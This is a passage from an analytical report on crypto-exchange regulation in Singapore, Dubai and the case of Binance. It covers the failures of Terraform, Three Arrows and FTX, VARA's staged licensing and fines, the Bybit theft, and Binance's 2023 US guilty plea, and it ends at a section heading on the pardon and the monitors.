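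Two South Korean entrepreneurs founded Terraform Labs as a Singapore company in 2018. It issued the algorithmic stablecoin TerraUSD. Holders could always exchange one TerraUSD for a dollar's worth of a second token, Luna, which the system created on demand. When holders lost confidence in May 2022 and rushed to make the exchange, the system created so much Luna that its price, once above $100, fell to almost nothing. The two tokens lost about $40 billion within days. Terraform had an office in Singapore, but MAS did not supervise it, and it had never applied for a licence.

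The hedge fund Three Arrows Capital had bought about $200 million of Luna and borrowed heavily from crypto lenders. MAS had some authority over the firm because it was a fund manager. Three Arrows registered in 2013 under a light regime that allowed it up to 30 qualified investors and S$250 million in assets, according to Hubbis' *MAS Reprimands Three Arrows Capital for Providing False Information*. It exceeded the asset limit for three months in 2020 and again from November 2020 to August 2021, according to Fortune (2022). In September 2021, it moved the management of its only fund to a company in the British Virgin Islands.

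MAS publicly reprimanded Three Arrows on 30 June 2022 for exceeding the asset limit and giving MAS false information. By then a court in the British Virgin Islands had ordered the fund's liquidation, and creditors went on to claim about $3.5 billion. MAS later barred the founders, who had turned to a new crypto venture in Dubai, from regulated financial business in Singapore for nine years. The asset limit was a useful test because MAS could have used it to see that Three Arrows had outgrown the light regime. But MAS published its reprimand ten months after the last breach, too late to warn the fund's lenders.

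Vauld and Hodlnaut took customers' coins, promised interest and lent the coins out. Vauld was based in Singapore but had much of its staff and business in India. It stopped withdrawals on 4 July, owing customers and other creditors about $400 million. It had applied for a licence but never received one.

Hodlnaut, founded by two Singaporeans, came closest to supervision by MAS, which approved its licence in principle in March 2022 but cancelled the approval after the firm stopped withdrawals on 8 August. Court-appointed managers later found that Hodlnaut had played down its TerraUSD exposure to customers before losing about $190 million on the token. Its licence application covered token swaps but not the lending business that brought it down, so a full licence might have done little for its customers. FTX's Bahamian registration had similarly left out its riskiest business.

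MAS argued that these supposedly Singaporean firms had little to do with its regulation, and it was right about the law. The losses also did little damage in Singapore. Tharman reported that the country's main financial institutions had no significant exposure to the failed firms and that the six licensed crypto firms had suffered only limited effects.

But the government already knew about the gap when TerraUSD collapsed. Parliament had passed the Financial Services and Markets Act a month earlier, in April 2022. Blockworks' *Singapore Crypto Firms Operating Abroad Must Now Be Licensed Under New Law* describes how crypto firms registered in Singapore had until then been able to do business abroad without oversight at home. The Act's licensing requirement was meant to end this, but it did not take effect until June 2025.

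### Temasek's loss and the alert list

FTX had no licence in Singapore, but its collapse embarrassed the government more than the earlier failures had. Temasek, the state investment company, had put $275 million into FTX and its American exchange, and wrote off all of it in November 2022. The loss was 0.09% of Temasek's portfolio, but Lawrence Wong, then deputy prime minister, told parliament that it had also damaged Temasek's reputation. Temasek later cut the pay of its senior management and the team responsible for the investment.

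Temasek examined FTX for about eight months and saw audited accounts before it invested. It had far more access than an ordinary customer and still missed the fraud, which casts some doubt on Ralph Winter's view that investors punish companies governed by poor law.

Singaporeans also asked why MAS had put Binance on its Investor Alert List in 2021 but not FTX. The list warns the public about firms that people might wrongly believe MAS regulates. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (2022) replied that Binance had been actively seeking customers in Singapore without a licence. Binance offered trading in Singapore dollars and accepted local payment services, and MAS had received several complaints about it. MAS said it had no evidence that FTX was targeting Singapore, although people there could use its website. MAS also said that it could not list every offshore exchange, and that a firm's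 absence from the list did not mean it was safe.

This legal distinction is consistent, but it probably did not match how the public used the list. CoinGecko, a company that tracks crypto markets, estimated from web traffic that Singapore was the second-largest source of visitors to FTX in 2022, after South Korea. Some Singapore users may have switched to FTX after Binance restricted its service there, in which case the warning about Binance helped an exchange that was in worse condition. MAS could not measure the shift. It had no figures for the public's total crypto holdings, partly because people also used overseas firms, according to its *Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Question On Public's Retail Exposure* (2022).

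MAS acknowledged that a licence would not have solved the problem, because licensed exchanges were then regulated only to prevent money laundering, not to protect investors. Quoine, FTX's Singapore subsidiary, had stopped withdrawals and joined the American bankruptcy, so its customers were no better off. FTX had bought Quoine together with the business that became FTX Japan, but Singapore, unlike Japan, did not require exchanges to segregate customer assets.

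### Advertising, custody and retail customers

MAS started by restricting advertising. From January 2022, crypto firms could no longer promote their services to the public in places such as train stations, and operators had to shut down their bitcoin cash machines. Menon acknowledged in August that people were trading more crypto despite the warnings. He said an outright ban on retail trading would probably fail because anyone with a phone could reach a foreign exchange.

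In October 2022 MAS proposed rules to protect customers, after Terraform and the lenders had failed but before FTX stopped withdrawals. In *FinTech in its element* (2022), Menon called the crypto downturn "an overdue cleansing" of bad business models, five days before FTX froze its customers' accounts.

The custody rules followed in July 2023, when MAS announced that licensed firms would have to hold customers' assets in trust, separately from their own, and compare their records with the assets every day. A firm that makes this comparison honestly will notice a gap like FTX's within a day. MAS also decided to bar licensed firms from lending out or staking retail customers' coins.

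In November 2023 MAS finalised its rules on retail access, business conduct and technology (Rajah & Tann Asia, 2023). Firms must check that retail customers understand the risks before letting them trade. They may not offer free tokens or other rewards for trading, lend customers money to trade with, or accept credit cards issued in Singapore. They must also handle conflicts of interest and keep their critical systems running reliably.

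These rules were slow to take effect. Parliament passed the necessary amendments in January 2021, but custody became a licensed activity only on 4 April 2024, according to Linklaters' *Singapore broadens Payment Services Act*. The segregation requirements took effect that October, almost two years after FTX collapsed.

### The rule for firms with only foreign customers

Until 2025, a Singapore company could run an exchange entirely for foreigners without a licence from MAS. On 30 May 2025, MAS announced that this would end on 30 June. According to Linklaters' *MAS Proposes A Regulatory Framework for Digital Token Service Providers* (2025), the licence requirement covers Singapore companies that provide crypto services abroad, and individuals and partnerships that do so from a place of business in Singapore. Anyone who continues without a licence risks a fine of up to S$250,000 and three years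 in prison.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (2025) said it would "generally not issue a licence" to these firms. An applicant has to explain why it wants to operate from Singapore without serving anyone there, and it should already be properly supervised in the countries where its customers live. Duane Morris' *MAS Issues Clarification on the Regulatory Regime for Digital Token Service Providers* (2025) adds that applicants need a legal opinion on their business model. According to the lawyer Eng Han Goh, the few that succeed must meet capital requirements, keep a compliance officer in Singapore and have annual audits.

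CMS's *Singapore's June 30 Hard Deadline for Crypto Firms Serving Overseas Customers* (2025) disputes the many news reports that treated the announcement as a sudden reversal, since parliament had passed the law three years earlier. MAS said it had stated its position as early as February 2022 and had contacted the firms it believed the rule would affect. They had time to prepare, but any firm hoping for a transitional period learned only a month before the deadline that there would be none.

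MAS gave two main reasons for refusing licences. Firms that serve only foreigners carry a higher risk of money laundering, and MAS cannot supervise them effectively if the regulated work happens elsewhere. Both reasons reflected a concern about reputation. If a Singapore company launders money for customers in other countries, newspapers and foreign regulators will connect the crime with Singapore even if nobody there lost anything. Such a firm brings Singapore a modest amount of tax and some jobs, while a scandal could make foreign banks more wary of the country's whole financial centre. Singapore had been reminded of this danger in 2023, when police arrested ten foreigners in a laundering case that eventually involved about S$3 billion in assets.

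FATF standards also require a country to license or register crypto firms created there, wherever their customers are, so MAS could not easily ignore these firms. It had to either build a system for supervising them or close them down, and an FATF evaluation of Singapore was approaching.

The argument that MAS could not supervise them is only partly convincing. MAS supervises banks with large operations abroad by working with foreign regulators. Cooperation on crypto is much weaker, as the Financial Stability Board found in 2025, so the difficulty was real. But MAS also had little incentive to spend money on overcoming it, as is usual for a home regulator.

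The rule still lets a licensed exchange with customers in Singapore serve as many people overseas as it likes. This is less inconsistent than it looks, because MAS has a stronger reason to supervise a firm well when some of its customers live in Singapore.

### Where the firms went

MAS said it knew of only "a very small number" of firms the rule would affect, and did not name them. When some firms began to relocate, MAS said they should not have been surprised, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Digital token service providers relocating should not be surprised*. Bloomberg News reported in June 2025 that the exchange Bitget was moving staff to Dubai and Hong Kong. The Singapore company behind WazirX, an exchange with mostly Indian customers, said it would move to Panama. Hackers had stolen about $230 million from WazirX the year before.

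Other exchanges had left earlier. Bybit, which is registered in the British Virgin Islands, moved its headquarters from Singapore to Dubai in 2022, according to *MAS adds one of world's largest crypto exchanges to list warning investors* (Hamzah, 2026). This was three years before the new rule took effect, so the slow and demanding licensing process may have driven away more business than the rule did.

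Firms continued to seek licences to serve customers in Singapore. The 37 licensed firms include OKX, which also has authorisations in Malta and the Bahamas. MAS issued further guidance on money-laundering controls in July 2026, according to WongPartnership's *MAS outlines supervisory expectations on AML/CFT/CPF for digital payment token service providers*. Gan told parliament that the FATF's 2026 evaluation had recognised MAS's effectiveness in regulating crypto firms. But a question in the Ministry of Law's *Oral Answer by Senior Minister of State Mr Murali Pillai* cites the evaluation's finding that penalties on financial and crypto firms were out of proportion to the firms' size and the seriousness of their breaches, which suggests that the fines were too low.

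### Whether Singapore exported the risk

Critics of the 2025 rule can object that it protected Singapore's reputation but did nothing for customers. An exchange that leaves keeps its users, its software and any bad practices, and may end up with a weaker regulator. If every careful financial centre did the same, the riskiest firms would gather in the places least able to supervise them. WazirX's planned move to Panama is a good example, because Panama had no licensing law for crypto exchanges.

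Customers lost very little protection when the firms left, contrary to what the objection assumes, because MAS had not been supervising firms that served only foreigners. Customers may even have gained some protection if an exchange could no longer advertise itself as Singaporean and benefit from the reputation of a regulator that had never inspected it. Some may also have ended up with more supervision than before, since Dubai and Hong Kong, where Bitget was sending its staff, both license exchanges.

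The criticism is more persuasive when MAS's decision is compared with what it could have done instead. MAS had more money, experience and foreign contacts than most regulators that might receive these firms, and it could have licensed a few of them under its new custody rules. It chose not to, and left a difficult job to other regulators. There were apparently few such firms, so this decision alone probably did little harm. The harm would be greater if other well-resourced regulators did the same.

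Bybit remained a concern for Singapore after moving its headquarters elsewhere. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion of its customers' crypto, the largest theft of its kind at the time. Bybit covered the loss with loans and purchases, and there is no good reason to think the theft would have failed if its headquarters had still been in Singapore. On 17 June 2026 MAS put Bybit on the Investor Alert List without giving a reason. Bybit, which claims more than 85 million users, said it did not serve people in Singapore and blocked internet addresses from there. If some Singaporeans use it anyway, MAS can warn them and refer illegal solicitation to the police, but it has no supervisory access to the company's books or wallets.

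## Dubai: a regulator created for crypto

Dubai is one of the seven emirates of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It has little oil, and its economy depends mainly on trade, tourism, property and finance. It has long attracted foreign companies with free zones, which are districts with their own business rules. In 2022, Dubai set up a new regulator solely for crypto, whereas Malta, the Bahamas and Singapore had an existing financial regulator supervise crypto exchanges.

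### The 2022 law

Dubai's ruler, Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, signed *Law No. (4) of 2022 Regulating Virtual Assets* on 28 February 2022 (Supreme Legislation Committee, official English text, 2022). The law created the Virtual Assets Regulatory Authority (VARA) and required a VARA permit for anyone who runs a crypto exchange in Dubai or transfers, manages or safeguards crypto assets for others there. Permit holders must also set up a business in the emirate, so each permit brings Dubai at least an office.

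The law gives VARA five objectives. The first is to promote Dubai as a regional and international crypto hub. Protecting investors comes fourth, after encouraging crypto companies to base themselves in the emirate. The order may mean little, but VARA's place in government also suggests that attracting business was a priority. VARA belongs to the Dubai World Trade Centre Authority, whose director general, Helal Almarri, told The National (2022) that the law would attract industry leaders from around the world. A year later, according to the Dubai Media Office, Almarri was both chairman of VARA's board and head of Dubai's Department of Economy and Tourism. He was therefore responsible for attracting businesses and for regulating some of them.

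The law leaves the treatment of customers' assets to rules that VARA would write. Its penalties are milder than Malta's. VARA can impose fines, suspend a permit for up to six months or revoke it, but the law sets no prison terms. The law also exempts VARA from liability to third parties for the obligations of the firms it authorises.

VARA regulates crypto throughout the emirate, including every free zone except the Dubai International Financial Centre. That centre has its own crypto rules under the Dubai Financial Services Authority, as Hunton's *Dubai Issues Its First Crypto Law Regulating Virtual Assets* explains. Abu Dhabi has a similar financial free zone, where Binance later obtained a licence.

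The UAE also has two federal regulators that deal with crypto, the central bank and the Securities and Commodities Authority. CMS's *New Framework for Virtual Assets in Dubai* describes the Dubai law as adding to their rules. Later in 2022, the federal cabinet delegated some of its powers over crypto in Dubai to VARA, according to CryptoSlate. A firm could thus choose among several regulators within the UAE.

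### Licences in stages

VARA licensed firms in four steps, which Unlock Blockchain and PwC (2023) both describe. It named the middle phase after the "minimum viable product" (MVP), a software start-up term for the simplest version of a product that a company can test on real customers.

| Stage | What the firm could do |
|---|---|
| Provisional permit | Rent offices, get visas for staff and open bank accounts, but serve no customers |
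| MVP preparatory licence | Get its systems and controls ready, but serve no customers |
| MVP operating licence | Serve institutions and qualified investors, meaning individuals with enough wealth or experience |
| Full market product licence | Serve the general public as well |

Pinsent Masons' *VARA's FMP licence rollout 'firm footing' for growth of UAE virtual assets* explains the limits of the provisional permit. The permit let a firm move to Dubai and announce that it had Dubai approval long before VARA allowed it to do any business with customers there.

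VARA began approving firms well before it had a full set of rules for them. In 2022 it gave early approvals to FTX and to Binance, OKX and Huobi. ForkLog calls the last three approvals temporary licences. VARA restricted advertising that year, but published its full regulations and rulebooks only on 7 February 2023, with immediate effect, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Dubai's VARA publishes Full Market Product Regulations* (2023). By then the law was eleven months old, and FTX had gone bankrupt three months earlier. The rulebooks required firms to keep customers' assets separate from their own and to hold reserves that matched what they owed.

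VARA presented this order as a method called "test-scale-adapt". A new regulator can learn a lot from a few firms before it writes detailed rules, and Malta's experience suggests that rules written first may suit few of the firms they are meant for. But a regulator that has publicly welcomed a firm will find it embarrassing to reject it later, and early arrivals can try to influence the rules that will bind them.

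The risk to customers depended on whether VARA let firms open before the rules were ready. Apparently it did not, since Unlock Blockchain reported that VARA had yet to grant any operating permits when it described the new regulations. But firms that already had customers in Dubai had until 17 November 2023 to start the licensing process, according to VARA's *MARKET Notice* (2023). Part of the market therefore operated without VARA licences for about 20 months, much as exchanges in Singapore did under their exemption.

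### FTX's approval

Cabral (2022) reported in *Cryptocurrency platform FTX receives 'viable product' licence from Dubai regulator* that FTX was the first firm to receive an MVP licence for an exchange and clearing house in Dubai. VARA approved the licence on 15 July 2022. It reserved the MVP phase for "select, responsible international players like FTX", according to a statement quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *FTX Exchange FZE Obtains Dubai's First Virtual Asset Service Provider MVP License*. Sam Bankman-Fried said the licence would let FTX "fully operate our exchange".

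VARA's *FTX Exchange FZE* (2022), published on 22 November after FTX collapsed, states that FTX's Dubai company was still preparing to open. VARA had not allowed it to take on customers, and it had not obtained the UAE bank account for customers' money that VARA required before any firm could start. VARA revoked the company's approval as of 10 November, the day the regulator in the Bahamas suspended FTX's company there, and confirmed that the Dubai company had "no client exposure".

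That statement covers only the Dubai unit. People in the UAE could have held accounts on FTX's international exchange, and VARA asked every firm in its licensing process to report how many UAE residents the collapse had affected and by how much.

The staged licence helped keep FTX's Dubai unit empty. The Bahamas had registered FTX's company within 60 days of its incorporation, but in Dubai FTX had held its MVP approval for almost four months and still could not open. The requirement for a local bank account was particularly useful because it meant that a bank also had to examine FTX.

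However, VARA's notice gives no sign that the regulator had found a problem before FTX stopped withdrawals. VARA had picked FTX as its first example of a responsible firm while Alameda was already spending customers' deposits. FTX could probably also have met the conditions for opening eventually. BitOasis, a local trading platform, received provisional approval in March 2022 and its MVP operating licence 13 months later, according to Gulf Business' *BitOasis secures MVP operational license from Dubai's VARA*. If FTX had moved at a similar pace and the run on it had come a year later, it would have had customers in Dubai. Staged licensing gave others time to expose the fraud, but it was luck that they did so before FTX opened there.

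### OPNX and BitOasis

Su Zhu and Kyle Davies, whose hedge fund Three Arrows Capital had failed in 2022, launched the exchange OPNX with partners in spring 2023. One of its selling points was a market for claims against bankrupt crypto firms. OPNX skipped the staged approach and opened without any licence.

VARA (2023) says it noticed in February that OPNX was advertising and collecting personal data from the public. On 27 February it ordered the company to stop. OPNX added some restrictions for UAE residents, but not to all its marketing. VARA sent a second order on 10 March, but OPNX launched anyway on 4 April. VARA then warned the public and reprimanded the company, its four founders and its chief executive.

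On 2 May VARA fined OPNX 10 million dirhams (about $2.7 million). It also fined Zhu, Davies, co-founder Mark Lamb and chief executive Leslie Lamb 200,000 dirhams each (about $54,000) for breaking its marketing rules. VARA (2023) reported that by mid-August the four had paid but the company had not, and threatened to refer the matter to the police or the courts. OPNX closed in February 2024, and it is unclear whether it ever paid. VARA acted quickly and named the people responsible, which many regulators avoid doing. But two orders did not stop the launch, and a large fine is hard to collect from a company whose main asset is a website.

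BitOasis was a milder case because the firm wanted to stay. It received its operating licence on 12 April 2023 on condition that it met certain requirements within 30 to 60 days, before doing any regulated business. On 10 July, VARA told investors in *MARKET NOTIFICATION : ALERT* (2023) that BitOasis had not met them and that its licence was not operational. Until VARA (2024) lifted the suspension on 12 April 2024, the firm could only close existing positions and process withdrawals.

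VARA licensed BitOasis while it still had unresolved problems, as Malta did with the exchange in ESMA's peer review. But VARA kept its leverage by withholding permission to trade until BitOasis had fixed them. The suspension lasted nine months, although the 2022 law caps suspension as a penalty at six months, so VARA presumably relied on the conditions of the licence instead.

### Fines since 2024

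Most of VARA's later penalties were against unlicensed firms. It fined seven in October 2024 (VARA, 2024) and 19 more a year later. The fines in the second group ranged from 100,000 to 600,000 dirhams, or about $27,000 to $163,000 (VARA, 2025). Fines of this size may close a small brokerage but would have little effect on a large international exchange.

In June 2026 VARA fined two such exchanges. VARA (2026) found that MEXC had served customers in Dubai without a licence from 2022 until April 2026 and had accepted users without the required identity checks. It found that KuCoin's operator had also served Dubai customers without a licence. Both firms cooperated and said they wanted to apply for licences. VARA did not state the size of either fine, so it is impossible to tell whether four years of unlicensed business cost MEXC more than a licence would have.

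VARA has penalised licensed firms too. That same month, VARA (2026) announced a fine, again without giving the amount, against CoinMENA, a brokerage it had licensed in 2023, after its inspections found weak controls against money laundering. In July VARA (2026) fined Shelbit, an unlicensed firm that had kept operating despite an order to stop in January 2025. VARA's record shows that it monitors its market and acts again against repeat offenders, but provides little evidence that the penalties deter them.

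### The grey list

The FATF put the UAE on its grey list on 4 March 2022, four days after Dubai's ruler signed the crypto law. The law did not cause the listing, since the FATF's assessors had visited in 2019 and their concerns were mostly about older kinds of business. The UAE agreed to investigate and prosecute more money laundering, identify the real owners of its companies, act against sanctions evasion and get more reports of suspicious transactions, including from estate agents and gold dealers. The FATF removed the UAE from the list on 23 February 2024.

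The European Union added the UAE to its own list of high-risk countries in March 2023. This list has a stronger legal effect than the FATF's, because EU law requires banks to run extra checks on business that involves a listed country. The two lists usually match, but in April 2024 the European Parliament rejected the Commission's first attempt to remove the UAE. The UAE stayed on the list until August 2025, almost a year and a half after the FATF had cleared it.

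Foreign direct investment in the UAE rose throughout, from about $21 billion in 2021 to $23 billion in 2022, $31 billion in 2023 and $46 billion in 2024, according to UN Trade and Development. These figures are hard to reconcile with the view that a bad reputation reliably harms a haven. They also differ from the usual pattern, as Kida and Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average.

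The UAE was an unusual case, though. Oil prices jumped in 2022, many Russians moved themselves and their money to Dubai after the invasion of Ukraine, and the government was offering long-term visas to investors and skilled workers. Investment might have grown even faster without the listing. The figures do show that a rich and well-connected haven can withstand the damage to its reputation, which a country like the Bahamas might find much harder.

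The grey list's effect on crypto licensing is less clear. Large exchanges came to Dubai in 2022 and 2023 despite the listing, and Bybit moved its headquarters there. But VARA had licensed only 14 firms by about mid-2024, soon after the UAE came off the list, and the number more than quadrupled over the next two and a half years. Better access to foreign banks may have contributed to this growth, but so may rising crypto prices and the newness of VARA's rules, which were barely a year old when the listing ended.

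The grey list may have influenced the regulator more than investors. VARA names the FATF's principles in its 2023 regulations, and one of its two main policy goals there is to earn international trust and respect for itself, Dubai and the UAE. A government trying to get off the list has a good reason to prevent scandals in its new crypto industry. The FATF was due to evaluate the UAE again in 2026, the year VARA fined MEXC, KuCoin and CoinMENA within three days.

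### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025 hackers stole almost $1.5 billion of ether from Bybit, the largest cryptocurrency theft up to that time. Bybit kept the coins in an offline wallet that needed several employees to approve each transfer. The hackers had tampered with an outside supplier's software that the employees used to approve transfers, so a transfer that looked routine on their screens gave the hackers control of the wallet. The staff noticed only after the coins had gone to hidden addresses, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*. The FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean state hacking unit.

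Bybit had called Dubai "the location of its global headquarters" the previous September, in a press release announcing what it called a provisional, non-operational approval from VARA (Bybit, 2024). Three weeks before the theft, the firm's entry in VARA's public register, *Bybit Fintech FZE*, still listed its exchange licence as "Pending". Bybit's managers could therefore run one of the world's largest exchanges from Dubai while its Dubai company was not yet allowed to serve any customers. The stolen coins presumably belonged to the international business, which VARA did not license. Singapore decided in the same year as the theft to stop companies from operating this way.

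Bybit bore the loss itself. Coinspeaker's *FBI Confirms North Korean Hackers Behind Record $1.5 Billion Bybit Theft* reported that it kept processing withdrawals and borrowed from other exchanges to replace the missing ether. Paul Hastings' *The Bybit Hack of 2025* found no apparent harm to customers. The firm's wealth and its competitors' willingness to lend protected them. A rule requiring exchanges to segregate customer assets would not have prevented the theft, since thieves can empty a properly segregated wallet as easily as any other.

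Repaying customers did not undo all the damage. In a letter to the US Treasury and Justice Departments, Senators Warren and Reed cited a US intelligence assessment that North Korea funds its military development partly with stolen cryptocurrency. That funding endangers people who may have no connection to Bybit or Dubai.

VARA told the newspaper Khaleej Times that it would "closely track" the matter until it settled, according to CryptoCap's *Bybit granted in-principal approval to operate in UAE* (2025). Paul Hastings noted soon afterwards that VARA had taken no public action, and VARA's *Regulatory NOTICES*, which covers 2022 to June 2026 with some gaps, has no entry on Bybit. VARA may have privately demanded changes as a condition of the licence.

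Sikder (2025) reports in *Bybit Receives UAE In-Principle Approval Following $1.4 Billion Breach* that another regulator, the federal Securities and Commodities Authority, had approved Bybit in principle on 18 February, three days before the theft. Bybit must therefore have applied before the theft, although Unlock Blockchain writes that it turned to the federal regulator afterwards. It then received a full federal licence while VARA was still considering its application. Unlock Blockchain says this raised questions about overlapping powers, although the two regulators later appeared together to stress their cooperation.

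In May 2026, VARA's *Bybit Fintech FZE (Bybit)* still listed the firm as approved only in principle. EconoTimes' *VARA Register Lists Bybit Fintech FZE's VASP License as Active* (2026) gives 20 June 2026 as the date of the full licence. That was 22 months after the first approval and three days after Singapore put Bybit on its Investor Alert List. The long wait suggests that VARA was not engaged in a race to the bottom, but a firm has less reason to fear a strict regulator if it can get a licence from another authority in the same country.

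### Rules and licences in 2026

VARA has kept revising its rulebooks. The second version, from May 2025, tightened controls on trading with borrowed money and on the distribution of new tokens, and clarified the rules for wallets that hold collateral. Firms had until 19 June to comply, according to Pinsent Masons. VARA has since added guidelines for derivatives and rules that sort tokens into tiers. *Dubai Regulator Balances DeFi Risks with Licensing Boom* (2026) reports that applications accelerated afterwards.

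The table combines that article's count for April 2026 with VARA's own figures from Aletihad's *Progressive regulations backed by effective enforcement* (2025) and Al Bayan's *7.43 تريليونات درهم تداولات الأصول الافتراضية بدبي خلال عام* (2026). Trading and asset figures are converted from dirhams.

| Date | Licensed firms | Trading | Assets under management | Investors served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
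| Around mid-2024 | 14 | – | – | – |
| November 2025 | Over 40 | Nearly $680 billion in the year to date | $2.6 billion | Over 3 million |
| April 2026 | Nearly 50 | – | – | – |
| November 2026 | Over 60 | About $2 trillion in 12 months | $7.6 billion | Over 4 million |

Dan Johnson, VARA's director general, told Al Bayan that the growth was due to clear rules. He also said that most early applicants sold crypto services to individuals, whereas banks and asset managers now deal with the sector regularly. This fits the theory of bonding, since such institutions usually need to know that a credible regulator has examined the firms they work with. However, part of the increase in trading may not be new activity, because when VARA licenses a large exchange, that exchange's existing business can be added to the total.

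VARA had more than 250 applications under way in November 2025, so the number of firms will probably keep rising. The firms already serve about as many investors as Dubai has residents, including children, or more, so many of the investors must live elsewhere. VARA's published totals do not show how many do, or how much the firms hold for those investors.

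## Binance: an exchange without a headquarters, then with one in Abu Dhabi

Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, dealt with Malta, Singapore and Dubai while they were trying to attract the industry, but it named no headquarters for almost six years. Changpeng Zhao, a Chinese-born Canadian programmer, founded it in July 2017 and initially ran it from Shanghai.

### From Shanghai to no fixed address

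Two months after Binance opened, China closed its exchanges, and the company moved abroad, mainly to Tokyo. Japan already required exchanges to register, and on 23 March 2018 its Financial Services Agency publicly warned Binance for serving Japanese residents without registration. At the same time, Binance announced its move to Malta, whose prime minister, Joseph Muscat, welcomed it on Twitter.

Malta passed its crypto laws a few months later, but Binance never applied for a licence under them. The press kept calling Binance a Maltese company. On 21 February 2020 the Maltese regulator, the MFSA, said that it had not authorised Binance and did not supervise it. Zhao replied that the exchange operated in a decentralised way and was not headquartered in Malta.

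Binance then stopped saying where it was based, as Weiss (2025) describes in *Binance has been proudly nomadic for years*. In 2020 Zhao told an interviewer that the Binance office was wherever he sat. The main company, Binance Holdings Limited, was incorporated in the Cayman Islands, but in 2021 the Cayman regulator said it had not licensed Binance to run an exchange from there. Unlock Blockchain reports that Zhao named Singapore, France and the UAE as possible headquarters. Binance withdrew its Singapore licence application in December 2021, a few months after Singapore's regulator had put it on the Investor Alert List.

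Binance operated without a home state, whereas firms that shop for a jurisdiction usually end up with one. It left China and Japan when the authorities there acted against exchanges like it, and it denied being based in Malta after the regulator there pointed out that it had no licence. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) sued Binance in March 2023 and alleged that the lack of a home state was deliberate. According to the complaint, as quoted by DL News, Zhao told an internal meeting that Binance spread its operations over companies in different jurisdictions to "keep countries clean", meaning free of violations of law.

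A more innocent explanation is that Binance's staff did work remotely from dozens of countries, and few governments in 2018 had a licence to offer a global exchange. This explains the early years better than the later ones, since Binance had several regimes to choose from by 2021.

Because no home country supervised Binance, no regulator had clear authority to inspect the whole exchange or demand proof that it held its customers' coins. If it had failed in 2021, customers would have struggled even to work out which country's courts to turn to.

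### How Binance kept its American customers

More of Binance's early customers came from the United States than from any other country. American law requires businesses that transmit money or crypto for customers to register with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime agency, check customers' identities and report suspicious transactions. These duties also cover foreign companies that do a substantial part of their business in the United States. Binance admitted that it had not complied, according to the Department of Justice's summary of the court documents, *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*.

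In 2019 Binance announced that it would block American customers and launched a separate exchange for them, Binance.US. But it did not want to lose its largest American traders, whom it called VIPs. They accounted for much of its trading volume, and their steady offers to buy and sell made it easier for everyone else to trade. Zhao and other executives therefore planned to contact the VIPs, help each one register a new account for an offshore company, and transfer their holdings to the new accounts. A trading firm in Chicago, for example, could keep trading from the same office in the name of a company in the British Virgin Islands. Employees also called American VIPs and encouraged them to submit information suggesting that they were outside the United States.

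Smaller customers needed less help. For years Binance let people trade after giving only an email address, so it could hardly enforce any ban it announced on residents of a particular country. It began asking all users for identification in August 2021, but those who had not provided it could keep trading until May 2022. The CFTC also alleged that Binance told American customers to use virtual private networks, which hide a user's location.

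Binance's matching engine automatically paired buyers with sellers. Binance knew that it had many users in both Iran and the United States, and that without a filter the engine would pair some of them, which American sanctions forbid. It didn't add a filter, and between January 2018 and May 2022 Americans and people in Iran traded over $898 million with each other on the exchange.

Plea admissions are imperfect evidence, because a company may accept the government's wording to get a deal, but Binance's internal messages support its admissions. One compliance employee joked that the exchange needed a banner inviting people who found it too hard to wash drug money elsewhere. Binance never filed a suspicious activity report with FinCEN.

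### The settlement of November 2023

On 21 November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective programme against money laundering, running an unlicensed money-transmitting business and breaking sanctions law. It agreed to forfeit about $2.51 billion and pay a fine of about $1.81 billion, for a total of $4.316 billion. The Justice Department credited about $1.8 billion of this towards Binance's separate settlements with the CFTC and two Treasury agencies. The department gave Binance only partial credit for cooperation because the company had been slow to hand over evidence, including recordings of executives discussing American legal requirements.

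Binance could continue operating, but it had to accept monitors, which are outside firms that a company pays to check whether it is keeping its promises and that report to the government. The Justice Department required one for three years and FinCEN required another for five. In 2024 the consultancy Forensic Risk Alliance took the first job and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell took the second. The monitors were an unusual gain for a market state, because they could look at Binance's records while the exchange stayed open. But they covered only money laundering and sanctions, not whether Binance held its customers' coins safely.

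Zhao pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme. The deal required him to step down as chief executive and pay a $50 million fine, according to InvestmentNews' *Binance to pay $4.3B in settlement as firm, CEO plead guilty* (2023). Prosecutors asked for three years in prison, but in April 2024 a judge in Seattle sentenced him to four months. He was free by the end of September and remained Binance's largest shareholder.

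Sam Bankman-Fried's sentence for the FTX fraud was 75 times as long as Zhao's, and much of the gap is explained by the charges, since prosecutors did not accuse Zhao of taking customers' money. The Securities and Exchange Commission came closer to that accusation in a June 2023 civil lawsuit, which alleged that billions of dollars of customers' funds had passed through an account held by a company that Zhao controlled. Binance denied misusing customers' assets. The agency dropped the case in May 2025, so no court decided whether the allegation was true.

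### Customers, dollars and personal liability

The United States had little physical control over Binance's main exchange. Zhao lived in Dubai, and the UAE has no extradition treaty with the United States, but he flew to Seattle to plead guilty.

Zhao had good reasons to settle. Binance needed orders from American trading firms, and it needed banks and other partners that dealt in dollars. Many of those banks and partners would probably have left if prosecutors had charged the exchange without a settlement. Zhao could have stayed in Dubai, but he would have risked arrest whenever he visited a country that extradites to the United States. None of this pressure depended on where Binance had its office. Janet Yellen, then treasury secretary, said that any institution, "wherever located", had to follow American rules if it wanted the benefits of the American financial system.

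Few other countries where Binance had customers could have done what the United States did. Nigeria tried in February 2024, when it accused Binance of harming its currency and detained two executives who had come for talks. One escaped within weeks. The other, Tigran Gambaryan, a former American tax investigator, spent eight months in custody before Nigeria dropped the charges. Nigeria had millions of crypto users but no control over a currency that Binance needed, and it obtained nothing like the American settlement. So a firm without a home state may have to obey the United States but be able to largely ignore smaller countries where it has many customers.

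American enforcement was also slow. Binance had been operating for more than six years, and had become the largest exchange in the world, by the time it pleaded guilty. The US Department of Justice put its profit from American users at over $1.6 billion up to October 2022, so the penalty was less than three times that amount. The profit figure understates the benefit of serving Americans, because their orders also helped attract customers from everywhere else. Zhao told employees it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission", and leaving aside his prison term, it is not clear that this was bad business.

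### The pardon and the monitors

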